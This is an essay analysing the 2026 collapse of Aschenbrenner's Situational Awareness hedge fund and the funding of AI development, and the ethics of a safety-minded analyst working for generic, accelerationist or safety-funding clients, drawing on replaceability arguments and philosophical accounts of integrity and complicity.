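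That is about 0.05% of the $725 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to spend in 2026. The estimate is probably too high, because much of the $3.1 billion was profit on shares the fund had bought at lower prices, not money spent on new shares. The fund also sold some AI-related shares short, which pushes prices down. One of Messinger's readers suggested that short selling might reduce wasteful investment in AI.

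The estimate could be too low if a company sold new shares while the fund's investment was raising its share price. A fund that puts $500 million into a $5 billion company might raise the share price by 10%. If the company then sells new shares that would otherwise have brought in $1 billion, it gets an extra $100 million. The company keeps that money even if the fund later has to sell everything.

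Imitators would add to these effects. Goldman reports that during the DeepSeek panic a large technology fund kept its shares after one of its analysts said that "Leopold says it's fine". But funds can file their Form 13Fs up to 45 days after a quarter ends, so anyone copying from them was using old information. By 2026 it was also widely known that data centres were short of electricity. Situational Awareness may have brought some investment forward by a few months, but companies that could sell scarce electricity at high prices would have attracted investment without it.

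### New money for Anthropic

The Anthropic purchase was probably a primary investment, since investors in a funding round normally buy new shares. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* estimated the stake at about $5 billion shortly before the listing. If the fund bought the whole stake in early 2025 and its value had risen to 14.8 times its purchase price, the fund paid about $340 million.

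On these rough figures, one private purchase gave AI development about as much money as $3.1 billion of listed shares would in a year. A former effective altruism strategist told Goldman that at the size of Aschenbrenner's fund "you're meaningfully providing capital". That was a fair criticism of the Anthropic investment, but much less so of the listed shares. But Anthropic had plenty of willing investors by 2025, so someone else would probably have supplied most of the money.

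One of Messinger's readers had made the same distinction in 2024, arguing that buying Google shares would hardly matter but that a venture capital fund that helped start the next Anthropic would. Situational Awareness ended up between these two cases, since it financed an AI developer that was already well established.

It isn't clear whether the fund supplied new money to SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power. Singh (2026), in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*, reports that the fund owned SharonAI shares worth about $440 million at the end of September. The fund's filing lists what it owned but not whether it bought the shares from the company or from another investor. The difference matters a great deal because SharonAI is young and still building its first large data centres.

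### The influence of the essay

Messinger thought Aschenbrenner's ideas and connections would probably matter more than the fund. Aschenbrenner's essay reached people who rarely read about AI risk, including national security officials. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, praised the essay highly. But he feared that people who wanted to speed up American AI regardless of the consequences would use it to justify doing so, even if Aschenbrenner disagreed with them.

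It is hard to say how much the essay changed, because some American officials would have wanted to race China anyway. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) compared the essay's forecasts with events up to May 2026 and found it more convincing on computing power and energy than on politics. For example, Aschenbrenner had expected tighter security, but the United States had loosened controls on technology exports. If the essay did influence Washington, its warnings about China seem to have had more effect than its proposals for caution.

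The essay also attracted investors to the fund, and the fund's early profits made Aschenbrenner look worth listening to. Sholto Douglas, a friend of his who works at Anthropic, told Goldman that the fund was a way to gain a credible voice in finance. But the fund also gave Aschenbrenner a conflict of interest, because he would profit if his readers adopted his expectations and bought AI shares.

### How the fund came apart in July 2026

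Situational Awareness made its gains partly with borrowed money. It began July with $1.60 of shares and $1 of short sales for each dollar of its investors' money, according to its own account, summarised in Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion wealth wipeout coming*. The short sales were meant as a hedge, because if all technology shares fell together, the fund would gain on them while losing on the shares it owned.

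The table shows what can happen to a fund with those proportions when the hedge fails. The price changes are illustrative.

| Step | Investors' money | Shares owned | Shares sold short | Positions per dollar of investors' money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the month | $100 | $160 | $100 | 2.6 |
| Owned shares fall 20%; the others don't move | $68 | $128 | $100 | 3.4 |
| The fund closes $51 of positions | $68 | $99 | $78 | 2.6 |
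| Its selling pushes owned shares down another 10% | $58 | $89 | $78 | 2.9 |

Leverage rises in the second row even though the fund hasn't borrowed more, because the loss comes entirely out of its investors' money. Banks that lend to hedge funds limit this ratio. When a fund exceeds the limit, they make a margin call, a demand for more cash or other collateral. A fund without spare cash has to sell shares. If it is large, its sales push prices down and lead to another margin call. It also has to buy back the shares it sold short, which raises their price and adds to its losses.

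The fund's hedges failed in July. Its shares in the memory companies SK Hynix and Kioxia fell by 55% to 65%, while Micron, which it had sold short, fell by only about 30%. It had also bet against software and outsourcing companies, some of which rose by as much as 50%. Overall, a 35% fall in the shares it owned and an 11% rise in those it had sold short would have been enough to cause all of the month's 67% loss.

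The fund was down 31% for the month by 22 July, according to Freedom Bunker. Two days later Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that 1 August would be "a particularly good time to add funds", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026). He may well have believed this, but he was inviting people to add money to a fund that was days from a forced sale.

Other traders worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, expecting it to have to sell soon. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Roytburg (2026) says in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that banks then demanded more collateral and that the fund sold shares to provide it. Reuters could not establish whether lenders had made formal margin calls, though one of Semafor's sources also described pressure from them. Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run.

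By Wednesday 29 July he was looking for anyone who would buy. He offered private stakes, including $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares, to two venture capital firms but made no deal. The Collisons spent hours at his offices while he negotiated with the hedge funds Citadel and Millennium late into the night. Before the stock market opened on Thursday, Citadel agreed to buy about $16 billion of listed shares at more than 10% below their market price. Situational Awareness used the money to repay its lenders and kept its Anthropic stake.

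The sale was badly timed for the fund's investors, and an owner without debts could have waited. According to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), a German account of the crash, the shares rose by 20% or more that same day. For every $100 of shares at Wednesday's prices, the fund received less than $90, and by the evening Citadel had shares worth about $120.

Accounts of the fund's leverage still differ. The Journal reported that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, far more than its own figures for the start of July imply. Part of the gap may come from timing, since losing about a third of its capital would raise the ratio in the table from 2.6 to 3.4. Aschenbrenner accepted responsibility and wrote that the fund should never have been in danger, but he thought that even a well-built version would have lost at least half its value that month.

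### Up 78% for the year, with investors who lost money

A dollar invested on 1 January 2026 was worth $5.39 by the end of June. A 67% loss then reduced it to $1.78, which left the fund up about 78% for the year. Many investors did much worse because they had invested after seeing the early gains.

| Investment | End of June | End of July |
|---|---|---|
| $1 on 1 January | $5.39 | $1.78 |
| $3 on 1 July | – | $0.99 |
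| Total of $4 | | $2.77 |

Someone who made both investments lost 31% of their money, even though the fund could truthfully report a large gain. The earliest backers did far better. The fund returned 193% in 2025, according to the German account, so a dollar invested at the start of that year was still worth about $5.20 after the crash.

It is uncertain whether investors as a group made or lost money in 2026. By the letter's figures, the fund grew from a little over $4 billion at the start of the year to about $40 billion by the end of June, and about 90% of the increase came from investment profits. That would mean new investors added about $3.6 billion. About $13 billion would have remained after July, well above the $7.6 billion total of the opening balance and the new money. These figures are consistent only if most of the new money arrived early in the year.

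Press reports after the sale put the fund's remaining assets at around $10 billion, which implies it held about $30 billion at the end of June. The opening $4 billion would have grown to $21.6 billion without new money. If investors added the other $8.4 billion just before the crash, their opening balance and new money totaled $12.4 billion, and they had $9.9 billion left, a loss of 20%. In an online discussion in August, one participant posted an AI model's guess that investors had lost 15%, with a range from no loss to 40%.

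Participants also disagreed about how much of the remaining gain came from Anthropic. One argued that the fund had lost nearly everything else. If a quarter of its money was in Anthropic shares, and those shares had risen to 7.2 times their January value, the reported 80% gain would mean the rest was worth nothing. Another replied that Anthropic's value had probably risen to only about four times its January level. In that case, with the same quarter in Anthropic, the fund's other holdings would have finished July slightly above where they started the year. Neither participant had the fund's accounts.

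### Since August

The fund stopped borrowing and selling short after the crash, but it was buying again by September. According to Protos, it used options that it paid for in full. Such options can't lose more than their price, so banks can't force a sale, but they can still become worthless if the shares stay flat or fall. The fund could therefore recover from a mistake more easily, but its bets were still very risky.

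Prices fell again in October, when SharonAI's shares dropped 58% and every other holding in the fund's latest filing also fell, according to a CNBC analysis reported in NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026). If the fund kept all its SharonAI shares, it lost about $255 million on them that month. It may have sold some after the end of September, the date the filing covers.

In his November letter, Aschenbrenner reported a loss of 65% for the third quarter and a gain of 88.5% for the first nine months of the year. He is hiring a chief risk officer and isn't accepting new money for now, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026). He expects to sell short again one day, and perhaps to borrow again on a smaller scale. Hedgeweek, citing the Financial Times, had reported a few days earlier that he was already discussing loans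 with banks and might raise more money in 2027.

The fund now depends heavily on Anthropic, since a $5 billion stake would be up to half of everything it owns. Aschenbrenner is married to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. According to Freedom Bunker, he said that the couple never discuss confidential company information and that trades in Anthropic shares need advance approval. He also told investors that the SEC had asked about July, which is common after a large collapse and doesn't imply that anyone broke the law.

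### Whose fund was it?

The crash started an argument among rationalists and effective altruists about whether they were partly responsible for the fund. One critic wrote that effective altruists had picked Aschenbrenner to run their hedge fund. Others replied that nobody had picked him. He had wanted to start a fund, and he raised his first money mainly from technology investors outside the movement.

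Some effective altruists invested in the fund. One participant guessed that they supplied a minority of the money and that the fund would have started without them. No list of the limited partners is public, so outsiders can't check the guess. If it is right, most of the gains belonged to people who had never promised to spend them on AI safety.

Shulman's role as research director makes it harder to treat the fund as one young man's private venture. Another participant had apparently counted him among people who trust track records and expert opinion over their own clever arguments. Wei Dai, who had argued with Shulman about AI strategy in 2013, questioned this description because the fund had borrowed so heavily and then blown up.

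The fund reminded several participants of FTX. They saw another confident young man with links to effective altruism, very little experience and a lot of other people's money. One of them thought the movement should have learned to be more suspicious of such people, but credited it with being sceptical in much of its early discussion of Aschenbrenner's essay and plans. Another participant didn't think the fund was comparable to FTX, or that it was an effective altruist venture.

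The comparison with FTX is reasonable as a warning about inexperience and risk, but not about dishonesty. FTX secretly used its customers' deposits, while nobody has shown that Situational Awareness took money it had no right to invest. Its investors had chosen a hedge fund that made concentrated bets on AI, although they may not have known how quickly its lenders could force it to sell.

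## The same analyst's job for three kinds of client

Critics of Situational Awareness objected to several things at once, including what it bought, how much it borrowed and whom it made rich. To see how much the client alone matters, suppose an analyst who is worried about AI researches AI-related shares. Her salary, reports and recommended trades would be the same whether her client was a generic institution, an accelerationist or a donor who funds AI safety.

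### Three real clients

Jane Street, a New York trading firm, is close to a generic institution. It trades mostly with its own money, so the profits go to its owners and staff. It has no declared aim for AI beyond making money from it. Effective altruists have long seen it as a good place to earn money to donate, and Bankman-Fried worked there before founding FTX.

But a generic institution can still finance AI directly. With Intelligence's *Focus on AI companies fuels fastest-growing hedge fund managers in industry’s history* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Jane Street and Situational Awareness were in talks to lead a $1 billion funding round, which would be primary investment, for FluidStack, a data-centre company with important contracts with Google. A public pension fund is a purer example of a generic institution, since it eventually has to spend its gains on pensions.

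Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture capital firm, fits the description of an accelerationist principal. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". In August 2025 the firm helped to launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started with more than $100 million committed by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. The group wants one national set of AI rules instead of many state laws. The first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety bill.

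One kind of client is a donor who funds AI safety, such as Good Ventures Foundation. Its tax return, *Form 990-PF*, for the year to June 2023 shows that it paid $1,562,165 for investment management to Value Aligned Research Advisors (VARA), a firm in Princeton, New Jersey. In the same year, the foundation gave about $9.2 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center. An analyst at VARA was therefore helping to earn money for one of the largest funders of AI safety.

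VARA charges up to 1% of assets a year, according to TrueAdvisor's *Value Aligned Research Advisors, LLC*. At that rate, the foundation's payment implies that VARA managed an average of at least $156 million for it, though the amount could be smaller if the payment included a share of profits. With Intelligence reports that VARA's early clients were mainly philanthropic foundations. When VARA managed $9.1 billion, charities still owned 43% of that, or about $3.9 billion, according to FINTRX's *Value Aligned Research Advisors, LLC*.

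Ben Hoskin and David Field, who run VARA, came from ordinary finance jobs. Hoskin had been a bond trader and a BlackRock analyst, and Field had worked at Hudson River Trading. According to the iter.ca blog post *What is Value Aligned Research Advisors?*, VARA's staff and investors mostly have links to effective altruism. The post also reports that VARA's SEC brochure lists "Artificial Intelligence takeover attempts" among the risks to its investments, an unusual warning from an investment firm. But VARA isn't a charity, and its clients decide whether any of the profits go to AI safety.

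### What an extra $2 million does

Suppose the analyst's research earns her principal $20 million a year, and the person who would otherwise have the job would earn the principal $18 million. Her counterfactual contribution is the $2 million difference. The table shows what each principal might do with it.

| Client | Share that speeds up AI | Amount | Share for AI safety | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
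| Generic institution | 0.5% | $10,000 | 0% | $0 |
| Accelerationist principal | 10% | $200,000 | 0% | $0 |
| Safety donor | 0.5% | $10,000 | 10% | $200,000 |

All the shares are assumptions, and the comparison depends on them much more than on the analyst's skill. If she earned every client twice as much, all the amounts would double, but the accelerationist would still do 20 times as much as the generic institution to speed up AI.

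A pension fund's annual report is good evidence for the share of a generic institution's extra gain that ends up funding AI. If the fund keeps 1% of its money in venture capital, and about half of venture capital goes to AI companies, as it did in 2025, about 0.5% of the gain reaches AI companies this way. The fund will also reinvest some of the gain in listed AI companies, but this raises the total very little. On the earlier estimates for a $3 trillion company, buying $1 million of its shares adds only about $2,500 to AI spending if the price soon recovers.

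The 0.5% figure may be too low for a trading firm. If Jane Street put $300 million into FluidStack, that would be about 1.5% of the $20.5 billion it earned from trading in 2024. But a firm with that much income could have made the investment without the analyst's $2 million. The effect of that $2 million depends on how much more the principal spends when it becomes slightly richer, which could be close to zero for a firm that can already fund every deal it wants.

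An accelerationist's share is harder to estimate. Super PACs must disclose their donors, so the political part is mostly public. Suppose Andreessen Horowitz's partners supplied half of the super PAC Leading the Future's first $100 million over two years, and earned $1 billion a year between them. They would be spending 2.5% of their income on the super PAC. To reach 10%, they would also have to put 7.5% of their income into new shares in AI start-ups, which is plausible for people whose business is funding start-ups. Comparing their giving and investing after good and bad years would provide better evidence, since it would show what they do with extra money.

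A dollar of political spending may also affect AI progress more than a dollar spent on data centres. The four largest technology companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, so if progress is proportional to spending, a month of progress costs about $60 billion. If a $100 million campaign has a 1% chance of blocking a law that would have slowed AI by a month, its expected effect equals that of about $600 million of AI spending, or $6 for each dollar of the campaign. At that rate, if the accelerationist spent the whole $200,000 on politics, it would speed up AI as much as $1.2 million of AI spending. The 1% is a guess, and a group supporting stricter rules could cancel some of the effect.

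The safety donor's 10% is also uncertain. Good Ventures Foundation paid out about $321 million in the year to June 2023, and its grants to the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center were about 3% of that. It made other AI grants, but much of its money went to causes such as farm animal welfare and treating malnutrition. A donor like Tallinn, who cares mainly about AI, would give a far larger share to AI work.

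Foundations also spend their gains slowly. According to ProPublica, Good Ventures' expenses in 2024 were a little under 5% of its assets. At that rate, an extra $2 million would increase its spending by about $95,000 in the first year, and $9,500 of that would go to AI safety if AI safety gets 10% of the spending. The rest of the $2 million would be spent over decades, which may be too late if AI becomes dangerous soon.

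The gain could also disappear before the donor spends it. VARA's fund was up almost 200% for the year at the end of June 2026, then lost 44% in July, according to Hedgeweek's *AI hedge fund VARA loses 44% in July*. EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports VARA Fund Lost 33% During October AI Stock Retreat* (2026) said the fund lost another 33% in October, which left some investors up 13% for the year. An investor who withdrew at the end of June would have received more than two and a half times as much per dollar as one who waited until the end of October.

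Swings like these also make it almost impossible to check whether the analyst is worth $2 million more than her replacement. If luck moves her yearly result up or down by $20 million, a typical amount for someone with a large portfolio, she would need about 400 years of results to tell a $2 million advantage from chance. Analysts tend to think they are better than average, and an analyst who wants to donate has an extra motive to believe it.

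### If someone else would do the job

MacAskill's replaceability argument implies that the analyst should count only the $2 million she would earn beyond what her replacement would. If she turns down the accelerationist, someone else will earn it $18 million. The accelerationist will then spend $1.8 million on speeding up AI instead of $2 million, so her refusal prevents only a tenth of the spending her work would have supported. MacAskill used this kind of reasoning to defend taking morally controversial jobs in order to donate, since the person who would otherwise have the job probably wouldn't give away the pay.

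The calculation changes a little if she is choosing between two jobs that will both be filled. If she works for the accelerationist, the other analyst works for the pension fund. If they swap, the accelerationist loses $2 million and the pension fund gains $2 million. The accelerationist's loss reduces spending on AI by $200,000 and the pension fund's gain increases it by $10,000, a net reduction of $190,000.

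But investors who beat the market take most of their extra profit from other investors. If the pension fund's extra $2 million came from other pension funds, those funds would also have spent about 0.5% of it on AI, so her work for the fund would have almost no effect on AI through its profits. The accelerationist's extra $2 million would still add about $190,000 to AI spending. The dollar gap between the two clients hardly changes, but work for a generic institution starts to look harmless.

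On this view, the client matters only because it affects how much money goes to speeding up AI. To test this, suppose the analyst is so good that she earns a pension fund an extra $40 million, of which $200,000 goes to speeding up AI, the same amount as if she had earned $2 million for the accelerationist. If only replaceability matters, and the pensions do no particular good or harm, the two jobs are equally bad. Many people would still feel worse about working for the accelerationist, so they must think something other than the amount matters.

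The argument has a strange result when the other analyst is better at the job. If that analyst would have earned the accelerationist $22 million, the worried analyst would slow AI down by taking the job and making the client less money. This might be a reason to apply, but not to do the job badly on purpose, which would break her duties to the client. Few people would think it admirable to work for someone whose aims they oppose just because someone else would do the job better.

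80,000 Hours' change of mind about replaceability also weakens the argument. If the accelerationist has trouble finding good staff, the job may stay empty for months, or the best available replacement may be much worse. If her replacement would earn only $10 million, her counterfactual contribution to speeding up AI rises from $200,000 to $1 million. Firms compete hard for people who understand AI, so the safety experts with the rarest knowledge are the most likely to be hard to replace.

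### George and the laboratory

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams described a similar choice. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the work will continue without George, and that the person who would get the job instead would pursue the research with much more enthusiasm.

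A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much overall good they do, would say that George should obviously take the job. His family would have an income, and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought this answer was probably wrong, and that even if it was right, it wasn't obvious. People have commitments they build their lives around, and George would be acting against one of his. Williams argued that each person is specially responsible for what he himself does, and that asking him to set aside his deepest commitments whenever that would do more good overall is an attack on his integrity.

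The analyst's case against working for the accelerationist is in one way stronger than George's case against taking his job. George would slow down the research he opposes by taking the job, because he would pursue it less keenly than the person who would otherwise be hired. The analyst is more skilled than the person who would otherwise get her job, so by taking it she would give her principal more money to speed up AI. Her donations or her influence on the principal would have to make up for that.

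Her case is weaker than George's in another way, because he would develop the weapons himself, while she only picks shares and someone else funds the campaign. Earning money for Leading the Future's backers may still contradict what her life is about if she has spent ten years warning people about AI. If she has only recently become somewhat worried, it may just be a job with an unpleasant owner. Williams' argument depends on a person's commitments, so it reasonably gives different answers to different people.

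Working for a pension fund requires much less of her. Its aim is to pay pensions, and she can help it do that without pretending to want anything she opposes. But someone with a strong enough commitment could object even to researching AI shares. The saver who didn't want to "invest in the end of humanity" might refuse to recommend chip companies to anybody, including a charity.

Working for a safety donor usually fits her commitments best, although she still has to hope, at least professionally, that AI shares rise. Tallinn's example shows that some people can accept this. Others may find it intolerable to celebrate a good quarter that they think has brought a catastrophe closer, even when the profits fund safety work.

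Acting with integrity can leave other people worse off. If the analyst turns down a job that would have let her give $100,000 a year to useful safety research, she avoids work she objects to, but the research doesn't happen. Williams accepted that consequences could sometimes outweigh integrity. In his other famous example, a traveller called Jim can save 19 prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought Jim should probably do it.

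### Taking part in someone else's project

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher, argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be accountable for harm even if they make no difference to it. His example was the 1945 firebombing of Dresden, in which more than a thousand bombers took part. Any one crew could have stayed at home without changing what happened to the city. If people are to blame only for the difference they make, no crew was to blame. Kutz thought this was absurd, and proposed that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it.

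This means an analyst who joins a campaign to block AI safety laws can't excuse herself by pointing out that another analyst was available. But that applies only if she is taking part in the campaign, which isn't always clear. A consultant who chooses which candidates Leading the Future should attack is clearly taking part. A share analyst employed by one of its donors intends to make a profit. She knows some of that profit will fund the campaign, but, like the cook in the firm's canteen, she isn't trying to block the laws.

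The answer probably depends on how the firm describes its work. If its partners present their investments, publicity and political donations as one effort to build AI faster, and she takes the job on those terms, she has joined that effort. If she analyses shares for a partner's family trust and never discusses politics there, her position is closer to the cook's, though she would still know more than the cook about how much money she is providing.

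Kutz's principle can implicate the analyst even when her client is a generic institution. Suppose she writes a report for Jane Street about the shortage of data centres, and the firm uses it to decide to invest in FluidStack. She has then intentionally helped to finance new computing capacity, although Jane Street has no wish to speed up AI for its own sake. If financing that capacity is wrong, she shares responsibility for it, even if the same deal would have happened without her.

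According to With Intelligence, VARA invests only in listed shares, so an analyst who works for a safety donor through VARA avoids this particular problem. She takes part in a shared effort to make money for clients who want to spend some of it on making AI safer. Someone who thinks profiting from AI is wrong in itself would still hold her responsible for helping them profit. Kutz's principle can be used to decide who is accountable if the group's act was wrong, but not whether it was wrong.

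### Degrees of complicity

Complicity also comes in degrees. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a humanitarian doctor, and the philosopher Robert Goodin set out what makes one helper more blameworthy than another. In a simplified form, their formula is

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how freely the person acted, how well she knew she was contributing, and how well she knew the act was wrong. Badness is how bad the principal's act is. Contribution includes how essential her help was or might have been, how directly it led to the harm, and whether she helped plan it. Shared purpose is how far she wants what the principal wants.

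Nobody can measure these factors exactly, but rough numbers show how they combine. The table is based on the assumptions that speeding up AI is equally bad whoever does it, that the analyst chose the job freely, and that she believes speeding up AI is wrong. The money from the earlier table stands for her contribution, with $200,000 counted as 1 and $10,000 as 0.05.

| Client | Knowledge of contributing | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
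|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic institution | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Accelerationist; analyst disagrees | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accelerationist; analyst half agrees | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Safety donor | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |

Working for the accelerationist is now 40 times as blameworthy as working for a generic institution, although it speeds up AI only 20 times as much. The extra factor of two comes from what the analyst knows. A pension fund analyst can only guess that a little of the profit will reach AI developers, but an accelerationist has usually announced its plans. Working for the accelerationist is still twice as blameworthy if both jobs speed up AI by the same amount, as in the example of the pension fund that gains $40 million.

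The formula gives less weight to the client's aims than many people would expect, because it counts them only when the analyst shares them. An analyst worried about AI doesn't start out sharing an accelerationist's aims, though she might come to share them after a few years of working with people who do.

The rows for the generic institution and the safety donor are identical because the formula measures only blame for contributing to harm, not the good that a client does. Lepora and Goodin think that people should weigh complicity against the good they can do, and that being complicit is sometimes right. They discuss the camps for Rwandan refugees in 1994, where people who had carried out the genocide controlled much of the food aid. The French branch of Doctors Without Borders left, while others stayed to treat people who would otherwise have died. An analyst could likewise accept a little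 blame for helping to fund AI to earn $200,000 for safety work.

This all assumes the accelerationist is doing something wrong. Andreessen, for example, thinks delaying AI will kill people better medicine could have saved. Supporting candidates is also a normal part of democratic politics. Someone who agrees with him has nothing to be complicit in. But the worried analyst believes hurrying is reckless, and she has to judge her choice by that belief. She would be helping with something she already thinks could kill everyone, while a colleague who has never taken the danger seriously may be guilty of not thinking hard enough about it.

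### Why the client might not matter

Money from different sources is interchangeable. Andreessen Horowitz's commitment to Leading the Future didn't depend on how one share analyst performed, and the firm would have found the money in a bad year too. If the accelerationist client already spends as much on politics as it wants to, another $2 million might go towards a partner's house. The share of the extra profit that speeds up AI would then be far below 10%, perhaps no higher than a pension fund's.

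The trades are also largely the same. Hedgeweek reports that VARA and Situational Awareness had 15 stocks in common at the end of March 2026, including CoreWeave and Bloom Energy. These made up about 93% of Situational Awareness's disclosed shares and 27% of VARA's. Few listed companies' profits depend mainly on AI, so funds that bet on AI tend to own the same ones, as Hedgeweek's *AI boom fuels wave of new hedge fund launches* noted. If buying CoreWeave's shares helps the company build data centres, that is equally true when the buyer is a charity.

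Pension funds and university endowments supply much of the money that venture capital firms invest, and pay those firms fees to manage it. An analyst who refuses to work for an accelerationist venture capitalist and joins a pension fund instead may be earning money for one of that venture capitalist's investors.

The most appealing argument for taking the job is that a safety-minded analyst could moderate the client. She would need little influence to offset the harm. If the accelerationist plans to spend $50 million on speeding up AI, a cut of just 0.4% would cancel out the $200,000. A 4% chance of persuading it to cut the budget by a tenth would be enough. She might also persuade it to support a modest safety law, or to stop attacking candidates who propose one.

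But a 4% chance is quite high for someone employed to pick shares. Partners who have funded a political campaign have usually heard the arguments against it, and they can reply that they hired her for her views on electricity supply. 80,000 Hours warned about the temptation to overestimate one's influence, which is especially strong here because believing in that influence makes a well-paid job look noble. Moderation is more plausible if she is senior, and if the principal has changed its mind on similar questions before and has asked for her opinion on AI policy. She could test this before accepting by asking the partners what they disagree with her about and what might change their minds.

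### Why the client might matter

The extra profit may still have an effect even though money is interchangeable. Over many years a richer client does more of what it wants, and an accelerationist client wants AI to move faster. An extra $2 million may not change its spending this year, but it might spend more once good analysts have together made it $200 million richer. Each analyst could then fairly claim to have funded a small part of its next campaign, even if none could trace her contribution to a particular advertisement.

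Buying shares in most listed companies does little to speed up AI, so when two clients make the same trades, most of what remains to be judged is how each uses the profits. Clients can also use the same research differently. VARA can buy only listed shares, but Jane Street can put money directly into a data-centre company, so a generic institution may occasionally do more harm with a report than you would expect from its aims.

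People judge the same work differently when the worker knows what the client plans to do with it. A shopkeeper who sells a can of petrol to a stranger has done nothing wrong, even if one stranger in a thousand is an arsonist. But if a man says he is going to burn down a house, the shopkeeper shouldn't sell him the petrol, even if the shop next door would. An accelerationist is more like a man who plans to burn off some dry grass to protect his village, but the shopkeeper thinks the wind will carry the fire to the houses. The man means well and may be right about the wind, but a shopkeeper who is convinced he is wrong still has good reason not to help.

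The analyst's reputation could do more harm than her research does. If she is known for her work on AI safety, an accelerationist that employs her can tell journalists and politicians that serious people who worry about AI are on its side. If this made a $100 million campaign 1% more effective, it would be worth $1 million to the campaign, five times the money her research adds. A generic institution has little political use for her reputation, and for a safety donor it may do some good. The effect is close to zero for an analyst nobody has heard of.

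How much worse it is to work for an accelerationist than for a pension fund depends partly on who the analyst is. If she is little known and easily replaced, the difference is mostly in the money she makes for the client, and it could be small. If she is a well-known safety researcher with rare skills, the accelerationist is a much worse choice, because he benefits from both the money she makes him and her reputation. Even the little-known analyst would need a good reason to work for him, since she can earn the same salary elsewhere without the extra harm.

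### Funds with mixed owners and one-off advice

Few clients fit neatly into one category. An ordinary hedge fund, for example, might have pension funds as investors and accelerationists as partners. If the partners take 20% of the profit, they get $400,000 of the analyst's extra $2 million and spend $40,000 of it on speeding up AI. The investors get the other $1.6 million, and $8,000 of that goes to speeding up AI. The total is $48,000, nearly five times the amount for a generic institution but only about a quarter of the amount for a pure accelerationist.

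Andreessen Horowitz is a mixed case, since much of what its funds earn belongs to outside investors. An analyst who invested the partners' own wealth would help their political aims more than one who worked on a fund for pension schemes. Situational Awareness LP is also a mixed case, because its gains went to backers with very different views of AI.

VARA has become a mixed case too. Until 2025 it managed money only in separate accounts, which belong to individual clients. TrueAdvisor lists only two clients from when VARA managed about $540 million. VARA then opened a hedge fund, which grew to $15 billion by the spring of 2026, while the separate account held about $5 billion, according to With Intelligence. If all the separate money belonged to charities and none of the fund's money did, charities would own a quarter of the total. They would receive at most $500,000 of the extra $2 million.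 If 10% of that went to AI safety, the analyst would have raised $50,000 for it instead of $200,000.

A client with a separate account also has more control than an investor in the fund. TrueAdvisor notes that clients can restrict what VARA buys for them, so a foundation could tell it to avoid particular companies. Insider Monkey's *Inside Wall Street’s Fastest-Growing AI Hedge Fund* (2026) reports that VARA still invested mainly in cloud companies, data-centre builders and power suppliers in December 2026, after heavy losses and rumours that it might have to close.

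Someone considering a job at a mixed fund should ask who owns the partners' share of the fund and what those owners have funded. One partner's $5,000 donation to a politician isn't a reason to turn down the job. But if the three people who receive most of the profit have each given millions to defeat AI safety laws, then regardless of its marketing, the fund is closer to an accelerationist principal.

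One-off advice usually does less harm because it earns the client less. Suppose an accelerationist pays the analyst $10,000 for a two-hour briefing on electricity shortages and expects to make $200,000 from it. If another expert's briefing would have been worth $180,000, hers adds $20,000, of which $2,000 goes to speeding up AI. She doesn't join the firm or help plan what it does, but she also has almost no chance to moderate it, so she shouldn't count such influence as a benefit.

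The content of the advice matters more than the time it takes. If she sells the same report on chip supply to 300 subscribers, she helps the accelerationist no more than any other subscriber, and cancelling its subscription would achieve little. A private briefing about a bottleneck that nobody else has noticed could be worth far more to the client than $200,000. Two hours spent advising the client on which arguments would persuade worried voters to oppose a safety law could do more harm than a year of picking shares, because she would be helping directly with the part of its work that she thinks is dangerous.

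## Giving the gains away: when donations outweigh the harm

In the previous section's comparison, an analyst added $10,000 a year to spending on faster AI if she worked for a generic institution, and $200,000 if she worked for an accelerationist. Donating much of her pay to AI safety could do more good than her work does harm, but only if she gives enough, the money reaches AI safety groups, and the grants work.

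### The break-even rate

The analyst gives $400,000 a year, but she would have given $100,000 in another job, so the job adds only $300,000. Let *h* be the number of safety dollars it takes to undo the harm of one dollar spent on speeding up AI. Her gifts outweigh the harm if

*h* < extra giving ÷ extra spending on faster AI

Her donations can justify working for the generic institution if undoing the harm of one dollar takes no more than 30 dollars donated to safety. For the accelerationist, the limit is 1.5 dollars. If it takes ten dollars, she can justify working for the generic institution but not for the accelerationist.

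If she counted the whole $400,000, the limits would be 40 and 2, which is a third too high. They would also be too high if she ignored the good she would do in the other job. If she would otherwise be a safety researcher, and her work would be worth $200,000 a year more to a charity than the next candidate's, the finance job adds only $100,000 of good, and the limits drop to 10 and 0.5.

Several other things can lower the limit:

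limit = (extra giving × quality × delay × chance of payment) ÷ (extra spending on faster AI + endorsement)

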